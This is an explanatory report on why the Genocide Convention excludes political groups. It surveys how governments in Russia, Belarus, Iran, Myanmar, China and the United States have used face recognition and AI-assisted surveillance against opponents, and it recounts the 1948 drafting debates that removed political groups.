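# The Genocide Convention, Political Groups and AI-Enabled Targeting of Political Opponents

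## What does the Genocide Convention protect, and what is AI-enabled targeting?

The Genocide Convention is a treaty that makes it a crime to set out to destroy certain kinds of human groups. The UN General Assembly adopted it unanimously on 9 December 1948, three years after the end of the Holocaust, and it took effect on 12 January 1951. Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer, had coined the word "genocide" in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, his 1944 book on the Nazi occupation. The Convention now has 154 parties. The latest is Djibouti, which acceded in February 2026, according to the entry *Convention on the prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. About forty UN members have not joined, but they are still bound by the ban on genocide and the duty to prevent and punish it. As the United Nations explains in *Ratification of the Genocide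 Convention*, these obligations are also part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

The Genocide Convention protects four kinds of group, but not political groups. The drafters voted to include political groups but reversed that decision before the end of 1948. The omission matters in a new way now that governments can use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify their opponents, track them, and choose which of them to arrest or attack.

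### The crime in Article II

Article II defines genocide as any one of five acts, provided that whoever commits it has the "intent to destroy, in whole or in part," a group of a protected kind. The article closes the list of kinds: it covers "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such". ("Ethnical" is simply an older form of "ethnic".) The five acts are:

- killing members of the group;
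- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- deliberately imposing living conditions, such as starvation, that are meant to destroy the group physically;
- imposing measures to prevent births within the group;
- taking the group's children by force and giving them to another group.

A genocide can therefore happen without a massacre. In other respects, the drafters deliberately kept the definition narrow. *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, a 2008 introductory note for the UN by the legal scholar William Schabas, recounts that they rejected "cultural genocide" but kept the transfer of children as an exception. They also voted down, by a wide margin, a sixth act that would have covered driving people from their homes. In 2007 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, held that the "part" in the phrase "in part"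 must be substantial enough for its loss to affect the group as a whole.

Genocide requires not only the intent to kill that murder requires but also an aim to destroy the group itself, which lawyers call specific intent. Suppose a militia kills two hundred villagers from a religious minority because it wants their farmland, and spares every family that signs its fields away. The killings are deliberate and criminal, but nothing in them suggests that the militia wants to destroy the minority. Now suppose the militia hunts down families who have already given up their land and fled, and kills the children with the adults. Greed for land no longer explains these killings, and they begin to suggest an aim to destroy the minority.

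The words "as such" mean that the attacker must target people because they belong to the group, so that the group itself is the real target. A government might shoot several thousand striking miners in a region where nearly every miner comes from one ethnic minority. Almost all the dead would belong to a protected group, but if the government shot them for striking, and would have shot strikers of any origin, it did not attack the minority as such. Real cases are seldom this clear, because politics and ethnicity often overlap, and a government accused of genocide has every reason to insist that it targeted only its opponents.

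Officials seldom write down that they want to destroy a group, so judges usually have to infer intent from conduct. Under the International Court of Justice's strict test, genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. On 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the court found this test met and ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in 2017. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, stresses that genocidal intent need not be the perpetrator's only intent, a point on which all the judges agreed. An army may want to expel a people or punish it collectively, and also want to destroy it.

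The judges were divided over the evidence. On the day of the ruling, Marko Milanovic reported in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that the six dissenters accused the majority of reading "destruction" too loosely and, above all, of inferring intent from facts that fit forced displacement just as well. His first impression was that the court had kept the definition within reasonable limits but had become more flexible about proof. The split is a reason not to treat genocide as a bright line, because six of fifteen judges thought the case unproven even for a group that the Convention plainly protects.

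### Genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes

Genocide is one of several international crimes that may apply when a government attacks its own people. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists it beside crimes against humanity and war crimes.

| Crime | Whom the law protects | Intent the crime requires | Does a treaty oblige states to prevent and punish it? |
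|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide | National, ethnical, racial and religious groups | Intent to commit the act, plus the aim of destroying the group as such | Yes, the Genocide Convention, in peace and in war |
| Crimes against humanity | Any civilian population | Intent to commit the act, knowing that it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians | No general treaty yet; negotiations are under way at the UN |
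| War crimes | Mainly civilians, prisoners and the wounded in an armed conflict; some rules also protect fighters | Intent to commit the act, with awareness of the conflict | In part: the 1949 Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute "grave breaches", the worst offences in wars between states |

War crimes can only be committed in an armed conflict, so a government that rounds up its critics in peacetime is not committing war crimes. Crimes against humanity are the obvious alternative for political victims because they include persecution on political grounds.

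Crimes against humanity were once defined more narrowly. The tribunal that tried the Nazi leaders at Nuremberg confined them to acts after the war began in September 1939, which left out what the regime had done to its own citizens before then. That failure moved Cuba, Panama and India to bring a resolution on genocide to the General Assembly in 1946, and it is why Article I of the Convention covers peace as well as war. In the 1990s, crimes against humanity came to include peacetime attacks and a much wider range of victims. In Schabas's view, this expansion filled the gaps in the Convention "more or less satisfactorily", which explains why nobody has amended Article II, even though the statutes of later courts offered several chances to do so.

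How satisfactory that is depends partly on states' duties, shown in the table's last column. A party to the Genocide Convention must prevent and punish genocide, pass laws against it and grant extradition for it. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that the duty to prevent extends beyond a state's borders to wherever it has influence over those who might commit the crime. Crimes against humanity have no general treaty of this kind, although separate conventions cover particular acts such as torture. After five years of deadlock, the General Assembly agreed in December 2024 to open formal negotiations on a general treaty, and its legal committee discussed the negotiations again in October 2026 (Wetzel, 2026, *In Ergänzung zu Rom*). The talks are due to end in 2029.

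Lawyers often call genocide the "crime of crimes", and victims and campaigners want the word for reasons beyond its legal consequences. But in 2005 a UN commission that investigated the atrocities in Darfur, in western Sudan, insisted that crimes against humanity can be just as serious. Schabas thinks the argument over which name to use is often sterile. Cohen and Shany (2026) argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the court's approach to the Rohingya case makes genocide difficult to tell apart from crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing, and they doubt that this will strengthen the Convention. If they are right, the four protected groups gain an easier route to the word "genocide", while political groups remain excluded.

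### A guilty person and a responsible state

Two kinds of court can deal with the same killings. A criminal court tries individuals, including generals and heads of state. It decides what the defendant did and intended, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and can impose a prison sentence. The International Court of Justice hears claims by one state against another and cannot imprison anyone. It decides whether a state broke its obligations and, if so, what the state must do to repair the harm.

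Van den Berg and Deutsch (2026) report in *Top UN court finds Myanmar committed state-sponsored genocide against Muslim Rohingya* that the ruling was the first in which the court held a state responsible for committing genocide. The judges ordered a programme of restitution and compensation, gave Myanmar two years to report on it, and required the country to prosecute the perpetrators. The court has no power to convict individuals, so the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation and not a court, called in *Myanmar* (2026) for investigations of individuals to continue alongside the judgment.

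Individual guilt for genocide is also separate from state responsibility. Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995, and an international tribunal convicted several of their officers of genocide. When Bosnia sued Serbia, the International Court of Justice agreed in 2007 that the massacre was genocide, but it did not hold that Serbia had committed it. It found that Serbia had breached the Convention by doing too little to prevent the killing and failing to hand over the accused.

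Only states can bring a case to the International Court of Justice, as UN investigators note in the IIMM's *ICJ*, a guide to the Myanmar proceedings. The Gambia, a West African country thousands of miles from the Rohingya, could sue because Article IX of the Convention sends disputes about the treaty to the court. Some parties, including Bahrain and Bangladesh, joined on condition that no case go to the court without the consent of every state involved. A state that wanted to sue over the killing of another country's dissidents would have to base its claim on another treaty, unless it could show that the dissidents also formed a protected group.

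### Politicide

The political scientists Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr popularized the term "politicide" in the 1980s for mass killings that the Convention leaves out, mainly through a 1988 article in *International Studies Quarterly* that surveyed cases since 1945. They treated both genocide and politicide as state policies that cause the deaths of a substantial part of a group. In a genocide, the killers define their victims by ethnicity, religion or nationality, while in a politicide they define them by political opposition or social position. The killing of hundreds of thousands of suspected communists in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966 is a standard example of politicide.

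No treaty makes politicide a crime, so an ICC prosecutor could not charge anyone with it and would have to consider crimes against humanity instead. Politicide also differs from genocide in more than its victims. Harff and Gurr define it by policies and deaths, so a historian can apply the term without proving the specific intent that a court would require for genocide.

The Indonesian case also shows why "political group" has to include people who never joined anything. Many of the dead were communists only in the minds of their killers. This report therefore uses "political group" to mean people who share a party, movement or opinion, or whom the attacker believes to share one. Including perceived members matters a good deal when attackers rely on software to identify them.

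### Identification, tracking and action

AI-enabled targeting means using AI to identify people, track them, or select them for arrest, attack or other harm. For example, a government might identify a nurse who attends one demonstration by using face recognition to match her to her identity card photograph, and then use a model to rate her a likely opponent based on her messages and contacts. Both results are guesses and may be wrong. The government could then track her through cameras and her phone's location to learn where she works and sleeps. Finally, police might arrest her or a drone might attack her. This last stage may use AI, for instance to rank names on a target list or guide the weapon, but it may involve no AI once the list exists.

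The law has reasons to treat identification, tracking and action differently. Identification by itself injures nobody, so the rules on it mostly concern privacy, personal data and freedom of opinion. Even for a protected group, such as a religious minority, listing its members is not one of the five acts in Article II, though the list could later help to prove intent or form part of a conspiracy, which Article III also punishes. Tracking is harder to judge from the outside because police lawfully follow suspects every day. The same software can be used to track a bomber under a judge's warrant or every member of an opposition party, and legality depends on the purpose, authority and extent of the tracking. The harm from action is plain. Murder is a crime everywhere, whatever the victim's politics, but it remains open whether it is also an international crime, and which one.

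However, which group a government targets can matter long before anyone is hurt. According to the 2007 judgment, a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. If a hostile government builds a register of an ethnic minority, other states may therefore have to use their influence before anyone on it is harmed. The Convention creates no such duty if the register lists opposition voters.

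This report asks what follows from the Genocide Convention's omission of political groups when governments use AI against their opponents. Governments might be able to score, follow and kill critics without committing any international wrong. They might instead avoid only the gravest label, "genocide", and the duties that come with it, while other crimes and rules still apply. Or the omission might have neither effect, if the four protected groups can be read broadly enough to cover political opponents or other law carries the same weight. The answer may differ for the nurse's score, her phone's location and the knock on her door, and it depends first on what governments already do with such systems.

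## How have governments used AI against political opponents?

Governments have used AI against their opponents mainly to recognise faces. Police in Moscow have stopped known critics of the Kremlin in the metro after a camera matched their faces to photographs on file. Detainees' accounts, court records and the city's announcements support this. There is much less evidence that software has found opponents whom the authorities did not already suspect. Security forces in Iran and Myanmar have killed thousands of opponents, but nobody has shown that an algorithm picked out the victims.

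Face recognition works in much the same way everywhere. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, in its account of Russian city cameras, explains that the software converts measurements of a face into a numerical template, compares it with those in a database and alerts the police if it finds a match. This process does not identify political opinions, so officials have to decide who counts as an opponent. They may put a known activist's photograph on a watch list, or treat everyone who appears in footage of a banned protest as a suspect. In all five systems below, police or other security officials receive the results and act on them.

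| System | What goes in | What comes out | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow metro cameras, Russia | Passengers' faces and a database of photographs | An alert to police at the station | Detainees' accounts, court files, city announcements |
| Kipod, Belarus | Live video, old protest footage and state biometric records | Names, and alerts when a listed person appears | EU sanctions, press reports |
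| FindFace, Iran | Live and recorded video, photographs | Identities, movements and a map of a person's contacts | Leaked contracts |
| Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System, Myanmar | Identity card details, possibly faces, and a national register | A notice that a traveller is wanted | Press interviews, the military's figures, NGO reports |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang, China | Police forms and data from checkpoints, phones and utilities | Names for police to investigate or detain | A police app that researchers took apart, leaked police documents |

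### Identifying people after a protest

Police can search camera footage after a demonstration to identify the people who took part. Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow cases and found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. Courts fined some and jailed others, and about 90% of 153 appeals failed. In most of the surveillance cases, police used footage from the city. Only a few files mention a face recognition algorithm. Others describe a comparison with passport photographs, which an officer could make by eye. The records prove that police used cameras against protesters on a large scale but confirm the use of AI in only some cases. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Moscow's use of face recognition against a lone protester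 had violated his rights.

In July 2026 Alexander Bastrykin, head of Russia's Investigative Committee, the federal agency for serious crimes, said that biometric software had identified more than 400 people in over 3,000 video files in a single case, according to Interfax's *Председатель СКР рассказал о применении ИИ и IT-технологий для следствия* (2026). He described the case only as a crime against public security, and said the results had exposed people who raised money for terrorist and extremist acts and who urged Russians to break the law. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, an overview of AI in authoritarian states, opens with this announcement, but Bastrykin did not mention political opponents, and his wording leaves unclear who the 400 were. Russian law applies the word "extremist" to violent groups and also to the organisations of the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny, which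 a Moscow court banned in 2021.

Bastrykin had said in February that AI made some searches hundreds of times faster and that people still assessed the results, according to www1.ru's *Neuro-Investigator on Guard* (2026). That speedup is plausible for a task like searching hours of video for one face, but the claim comes from an agency with strong reason to promote its tools.

Belarus appears to have gone further in using old footage. According to The Insider, its security services ran images from the mass protests of 2020 and 2021 through software that can identify people from blurred pictures or partly covered faces. Police then searched, detained and imprisoned people years after they had marched. The European Union imposed sanctions on Synesis, the company behind the Kipod platform, over its role in the persecution of peaceful protesters. The sanctions reflect an official judgement about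 what the authorities used Kipod for, but do not establish how many prisoners the authorities found with it.

The Insider also reports that Turkey's security services used face matching to identify and detain about 2,000 protesters and journalists after the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in March 2025. But Turkey's interior minister announced a similar total for all detentions during the protests, and police seized many of those people on the spot, so the figure doesn't show how many people the software identified.

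The best evidence on Iran comes from leaked contracts. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) showed that from 2019 onwards Iranian companies acquired the face recognition software FindFace from the Russian firm NtechLab and passed it to the state through front companies. An internal company document confirms that the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's own military force, and the intelligence ministry used it. A 2020 contract covers searches of recorded video for up to 100 million faces, in under three seconds, and a 2021 contract provides for 200 live cameras. The documents show what the companies bought and what it could do, but not whom the Guards found with it. In one case from the same investigation, security forces obtained a bank's camera footage of a man handing out leaflets and went to his 13-year-old daughter's school to arrest her. Agents pursued her, and she was left with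 neurological damage. Her father mentions a camera but not face recognition.

### Following people and stopping them

In May 2022, Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee, stood alone in Moscow with a poster calling for peace in Ukraine. A little over a week later, police stopped him as he entered a metro station on his way to a protest and told him that the face recognition system had flagged him because of his activism. They released him after a few hours but detained him again that evening, when an official from the police anti-extremism centre advised him to avoid demonstrations because he had a young child. Police detained him in the metro three more times that year.

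Chernyshov's story comes from Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, for which journalists interviewed 29 people police had stopped in the Moscow metro. All but one had understood from the officers that face recognition had flagged them. Police held them for between ten minutes and eighteen hours and charged none of them. Seven said the officers told them the aim was to stop them protesting. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors repression, counted at least 141 preventive detentions in 2022.

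AI's contribution is clearest here. Officers reached people within seconds or minutes of their passing a ticket gate, which police with printed photographs could hardly do across a whole metro network. The police already knew most of these people from earlier protests, and officers also visited Chernyshov at home. The software added an easy way to intercept a known critic on any day the authorities chose.

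The software can also lead police to detain people without knowing the reason. A journalist named Ivanov told the International Press Institute (IPI), a press freedom group, that the police who stopped him in the metro did not know why the system had flagged him. According to IPI, his outlet later realised that the matching photograph came from its own Telegram post about his release after an earlier detention. A rights group told The Moscow Times that police were also using the system to seize men who had appealed against their call-up (*Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription*, 2025).

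Russia's network of AI-connected cameras is growing. NtechLab's chief executive said in 2023 that its system worked in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021. Leaked documents described by VSquare show at least 11.2 billion roubles in planned spending for 2024 to 2026. But The Insider reports that by May 2026 only about 7% of Russia's 15 million video cameras were connected to AI.

Myanmar's military government, which seized power in February 2021, tracks its opponents chiefly at checkpoints. Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) describes police entering travellers' identity card details on a tablet to check them against a digital population register. Those at risk include members of the Civil Disobedience Movement, in which teachers, doctors and other public employees went on strike against the coup. One striking teacher paid a broker about 16 dollars to look up his record,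 and felt able to travel only after learning that it did not mention the strike.

Human Rights Myanmar, an NGO, reports that "AI-powered targeting technology" led to at least 1,657 arrests between March and May 2025. The number comes from the military. Human Rights Myanmar notes elsewhere that the military claimed the system had flagged 1,657 "fugitives" whose images matched its database. Frontier's sources contradict the claim about AI, saying that officials were in practice checking personal details against the register by hand. If they were right, the junta's advance was a searchable national list at every checkpoint, and police could have made many of the same arrests without AI.

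There is better evidence that the junta aims the system at opponents. BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents* cites an official order confirming its use to arrest revolutionary activists, as well as deserters and fugitives. Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026) reports an activist database group's figure of 50,000 people on the target list, which the junta has not confirmed. The junta also has cameras that can recognise faces. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the authorities had begun using 335 Huawei cameras in the capital, Naypyidaw, seven weeks before the coup. Security forces still use older methods too. Fulcrum (2026) describes how they stopped people and ordered them to unlock their phones before the elections that ended in January 2026.

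### Arrest, torture and killing

Iran's crackdown of January 2026 is the gravest case and the one in which AI's role is least certain. Protests over the cost of living began in late December 2025, and security forces fired on crowds across the country on 8 and 9 January. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) gives estimates of 12,000 to 20,000 deaths by mid-January, of which one rights agency had confirmed 6,221 by 28 January. Abdelilah and Métézeau put the toll above 30,000. Security forces killed these people with machine guns and assault rifles, which can be fired into a crowd without any software.

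A human rights organisation estimated that the authorities had detained more than 50,000 people by the end of February, and the judiciary said it had issued over 8,800 indictments, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026). At least two protesters were on death row when the investigators finished their work. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports torture and enforced disappearances among the detainees.

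Face recognition could well have helped the authorities find people once the streets were quiet. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher who studied the leaked FindFace documents, told Abdelilah and Métézeau that he assumed the system was operating during the crackdown, because the regime needed every resource it had. Nobody could verify his inference on the ground.

Iran has automated punishment more fully in its campaign against women who refuse to wear the compulsory headscarf, which became a form of protest after Mahsa Amini died in custody in 2022. Cameras identify women with uncovered heads, and the system issues fines, blocks bank accounts and sends court summonses without police involvement, according to The Insider. The campaign also uses technology that isn't AI, such as the state's Nazer app, which relies on approved members of the public to report women in vehicles, according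 to UN investigators in *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent*.

In Myanmar, interrogators use data from detainees' phones during torture, and the military attacks civilian areas with drones. Human Rights Myanmar warns that the military could in future combine such tools into an automated "kill chain", in which software scores people and selects some for attack. The group's report lists many of the AI functions in the junta's databases as "potential", so it covers both what these systems do now and what they might do later.

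Governments seldom admit that they are pursuing political opponents. Myanmar's junta cites terrorism, crime and, according to Mon News' *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* (2025), election security. Iran's prosecutor general declared in January 2026 that all the protesters had committed "enmity against God", which carries the death penalty. Russian officials cite terrorism and extremism. Some of the people these governments pursue are violent, but a reader cannot tell which ones from the label alone. Who is on a government's list, and what they had done before an official added them, is better evidence.

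### Critics abroad

Governments have no street cameras in the cities where their exiles live, so they have to follow them online, often without AI. Hackers with links to Russian intelligence have sent deceptive emails to prominent exiles since 2022 to steal their passwords, according to research by the Citizen Lab and Access Now cited in *Surveillance of the population* by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). Russians who return home may face questions at the border, where officials inspect their phones and banking apps.

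AI developers sometimes learn of planned surveillance tools because users describe them to a chatbot. In February 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had banned accounts that used the chatbot to debug and promote a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services reports about protests in Western countries. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning another account, whose user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs. OpenAI did not establish that either tool worked as described.

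In a third case, in February 2026, OpenAI blocked a Chinese user who had tried to plan a campaign against critics of China, including Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, according to The Insider. The user's prompts led investigators to a network with hundreds of staff and thousands of bots. These reports are strong evidence of what the users wanted, since OpenAI could read their requests, but weak evidence of how common such work is, because a developer can't see the requests when a state runs an open model on its own computers.

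### Xinjiang, where the targets are a protected group

China uses similar methods against the Uyghurs, a largely Muslim ethnic minority, through its Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform operates in Xinjiang, the far-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app that feeds the platform. Officers entered personal details in the app, and the platform combined them with data from checkpoints, phones and other sources. It then sent officers the names of people to investigate. People could attract attention by using too much electricity, avoiding their neighbours or installing a foreign messaging app such as WhatsApp.

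*China Cables* (2019), published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, includes a leaked police bulletin covering one week in June 2017. That week, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed 706 in criminal detention. Few documents from any country link a system's output so directly to what happened to people. But Human Rights Watch found that parts of the app seemed to run on simple "if this, then that" rules, so mass data collection and a policy of mass detention may have mattered more than any sophisticated AI. China's government describes the programme as counter-terrorism and the camps as vocational training centres.

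Uyghurs are a protected group under the Genocide Convention, but people picked out only for disloyalty to the ruling party would not be. Software can try to guess ethnicity from a face. The EUAA notes that by August 2025 about 50,000 cameras in St Petersburg had an ethnicity recognition function, which the city wants to use to monitor gatherings of immigrants.

### Student visas in the United States

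Democracies also screen people for their opinions. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and would cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that a visa is a privilege the government may withdraw. Immigration officers detained several students, including Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article about the war in Gaza in her university's newspaper. A judge ordered her release after six weeks.

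A trial in Boston that summer suggested that officials had found many of their targets by simpler means. An immigration official testified that analysts had reviewed more than 5,000 names, largely from Canary Mission, a website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists, and had written reports on between 100 and 200 people. In September 2025 the judge held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by targeting noncitizens for their political views. The court record is good evidence of political targeting, but the main evidence that AI was used is what officials told a reporter.

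### An AI assistant for Russia's security service

Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) tried to automate this kind of desk work and failed. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes leaked documents about PAUK, a system that a small Kazan company was building for the FSB unit that other investigations have linked to the surveillance of activists. A web crawler would gather reports from news sites and Telegram channels, and officers would add material from closed sources. A chatbot would answer their questions, sometimes with a person's date of birth, phone number and car registration. The FSB supplied its own news briefings to train and test it, and more than 550 of the nearly 5,000 items in them came from independent Russian outlets.

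The Insider describes PAUK as a tool for automatically identifying activists and forecasting protests. Feoktistov and Koroleva describe a narrower tool, which officers would have used to search files and prepare briefings, with 30 users at first. The company never delivered a working system and stopped work in autumn 2025. According to The Insider, duty officers still write the daily summaries themselves, with the help of older collection tools.

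## Why did the 1948 drafters leave political groups out?

Police stop protesters in the Moscow metro, and Myanmar's military looks for strikers at checkpoints, but the Genocide Convention does not treat protesters or strikers as protected groups. The drafters left political groups out deliberately. The UN General Assembly counted these groups among the victims of genocide in 1946, and every draft of the Convention protected them until 29 November 1948, when the Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, removed them. The Assembly adopted the treaty ten days later. The United States, until then the main supporter of protecting political groups, asked for the change because it believed that many governments would otherwise refuse to join.

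| Date | Body and text | Political groups | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 1946 | General Assembly, resolution 96(I) | Among the past victims of genocide | Unanimous, with no count |
| June 1947 | UN Secretariat, first draft (E/447) | In | None |
| Spring 1948 | Ad Hoc Committee of seven states, second draft | In | 4 to 3 |
| 15 October 1948 | Sixth Committee | In | 29 to 13, with 9 abstentions (the usual count) |
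| 29 November 1948 | Sixth Committee | Out | 22 to 6, with 12 abstentions |
| 9 December 1948 | General Assembly, final text | Out | 55 to 0 |

### The drafts that protected political groups

In resolution 96(I), the UN General Assembly declared genocide a crime under international law and asked the UN's Economic and Social Council to begin work on a treaty. The delegates said that genocide denies a whole group the right to exist, as homicide denies a person the right to live. They also observed, as the legal scholar Matthew Lippman recounts, that racial, religious and political groups had been among the victims.

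All the members agreed to this, but it committed them to little. Schabas, in *Nuremberg and the Drafting of the Genocide Convention* (2022), notes that the full Assembly passed the resolution without a debate, minutes before it passed another endorsing the principles of the Nuremberg trial. Neither resolution obliged any government to prosecute or extradite anyone. The reference to politics also had a precedent in the Nuremberg tribunal's charter, which counted persecution on political grounds as a crime against humanity, though only in connection with war.

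The UN Secretariat wrote the first draft in 1947 with the help of three experts, Lemkin, the Romanian jurist Vespasian Pella, and Henri Donnedieu de Vabres, the French judge at Nuremberg. The preamble, which Schabas (2009) reprints in *Appendix*, described genocide as "the intentional destruction of a group of human beings", and the first article protected racial, national, linguistic, religious and political groups. Lemkin had opposed including political groups. Donnedieu de Vabres called the text a "maximum programme" from which the Assembly could choose what it liked, so its inclusion of political groups is poor evidence of what governments were ready to accept.

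Governments at first gave few signs of what they would accept. In June 1947 a UN committee on the development of international law declined to give an opinion on the draft because no member state had yet commented on it. Only two governments had commented by the time the Secretary-General sent the draft to the General Assembly, according to a United Nations note on the draft's progress. Britain doubted that the world needed a separate treaty and wanted to hand the subject to the International Law Commission, the body of jurists that was to restate the Nuremberg principles.

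France wanted the convention to protect political groups. In May 1947 it proposed to limit genocide to killings that a state carried out or tolerated, but to cover racial, social, political and religious groups. Its draft treaty of February 1948 covered attacks on people because of their "nationality, race, religion or opinions". The French regarded genocide as one kind of crime against humanity, a category that already included political persecution, so they had no reason to leave political groups out. But they opposed any ban on "cultural genocide", meaning the destruction of a group's language or institutions, partly because it might invite interference in the domestic affairs of states. Other delegations soon raised much the same worry about political groups.

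In the spring of 1948 the Economic and Social Council gave the drafting to an Ad Hoc Committee of seven states: China, France, Lebanon, Poland, the Soviet Union, the United States and Venezuela. All seven agreed to protect national, racial and religious groups, but they voted only four to three to include political groups. According to a United Nations paper on the committee's draft, the minority thought political groups were less stable, less homogeneous and harder to define than the others. The paper does not name the three states, but the Soviet bloc held only two seats, the Soviet Union's and Poland's, so at least one vote against came from outside it.

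### What the delegates argued in Paris

Every UN member had a seat on the Sixth Committee, which debated the draft in Paris from the end of September. The official records summarise the speeches, so they give the delegates' arguments but seldom their exact words.

Iran's delegate, Abdoh, made two objections to including political groups on 4 October, according to the United Nations' *Sixty-Sixth Meeting* (1948). He thought genocide was the destruction of a group with permanent characteristics, such as race, nationality or religion, which excluded groups whose membership was optional. He also warned that some governments would not ratify a treaty that protected political groups, because they were "rightly desirous of maintaining the freedom to suppress internal disturbances". An obvious weakness of the first objection is that people can change their religion or nationality too. The warning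 about ratification did not depend on any theory of what a group is, and it turned out to matter more.

According to a New Zealand government report on the session, Eastern European and some Latin American states argued that political groups lacked stability and homogeneity, a point the Ad Hoc Committee's minority had also made. Opponents also feared that including political groups would hamper a state's action against subversive movements at home.

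The draft gave governments little reason to fear that ordinary policing, or even suppressing a revolt, would count as genocide. The Ad Hoc Committee had explained that a civil war fought within the laws of war is not genocide, because nobody intends to destroy a group. The same reasoning applies to a government that jails the leaders of a rebellion or fires on its fighters. A government needed to keep political groups out of the treaty only if it meant to destroy its opponents as a group or expected others to accuse it of that. Fear of accusations was understandable in 1948, because the draft allowed states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, and delegates were still arguing over whether to provide for an international criminal court as well.

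Cuba's Ernesto Dihigo had presented the 1946 resolution on behalf of its three sponsors, and on 13 October 1948 he again argued for protecting political groups, as the United Nations' *Seventy-Third Meeting* (1948) records. But he feared that in a struggle between rival parties, private individuals might want a particular group suppressed, and a small country might then have to answer before an international tribunal for violence its government had never planned. He therefore asked the Committee to keep the word "deliberate" in the definition, so that only premeditated acts would count, and said Cuba would otherwise have to reserve its position on political groups. The Committee deleted the word by 27 votes to 10, with 6 abstentions.

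Mexico and the Dominican Republic had voted with Cuba for the same reason. Uruguay's delegate, Manini y Ríos, said that Dihigo's argument would have persuaded him if his government had favoured protecting political groups. It did not, so he voted to delete them from the list. In these exchanges, delegates treated the list as a question of how much risk their own governments were taking on. Even states that favoured including political groups wanted safeguards in return, and Cuba had failed to get one two days before the vote on those groups.

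Some delegates understood genocide in a way that left no obvious place for political victims. Lebanon's Azkoul thought the essential point of the definition was the killer's motive, which he described as racial, national or religious fanaticism. Czechoslovakia's Prochazka wanted the Convention to stress genocide's connection to the doctrines of Nazism, fascism and Japanese imperialism, and to act against propaganda for racial or religious hatred. On either view, wiping out a political party might be a terrible crime but would not be genocide. The Nazi example only partly fits these views, because the first prisoners at Dachau in 1933 were communists and other political opponents.

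France replied during the 1948 debates that earlier genocides had been committed on racial or religious grounds, but that future ones would be mainly political. The killing of suspected communists in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966 is the kind of case France predicted. The genocides that international courts have since recognised, including those in Rwanda and at Srebrenica, targeted ethnic or religious groups, but this does not test the forecast, because a court applying the Convention cannot recognise the destruction of a political group as genocide.

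Supporters of including political groups could also cite the Assembly's resolution 96(I), which named those groups. Ernest Gross of the United States treated the resolution as an instruction to the Committee. On 13 October he argued that the Committee would not be following it if the draft failed to protect groups against private killers as well as governments. He was talking about who could commit genocide, but the argument applies equally to the victims. The resolution could not bind the Committee, however, because the Assembly had asked for a treaty, and governments remained free to decide what they would sign.

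### Two votes in six weeks

The Committee voted to keep political groups on 15 October, at its seventy-fifth meeting. Writers on the Convention usually give the count as 29 to 13, with 9 abstentions. The New Zealand report has 3 votes against, almost certainly a misprint for 13, since the Soviet Union and the other communist governments held six seats and the same report lists the Eastern European states and some Latin American ones among the opponents. Iran and Uruguay had also declared themselves against inclusion.

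On 29 November, at its 128th meeting, the Committee reversed its decision by 22 votes to 6, with 12 abstentions. At least 23 of the 29 states that had voted to protect political groups in October did not do so again. New Zealand, which had voted for inclusion, abstained. If 13 states had opposed inclusion in October, then at least nine of the 22 votes for removal came from states that had not opposed it then. The 22 were well under half of the UN's 58 members, so a minority of states decided the point while many others took no side.

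The United States had asked for the change. According to the New Zealand report, the American delegate explained that his delegation now realised many states would not accept a treaty that protected political groups. The United Nations' *Hundred and Thirty-Third Meeting* (1948) summarises a speech on 2 December in which Gross gave a slightly different reason. He said the United States had agreed to the omission because it wanted the Committee to approve the Convention unanimously.

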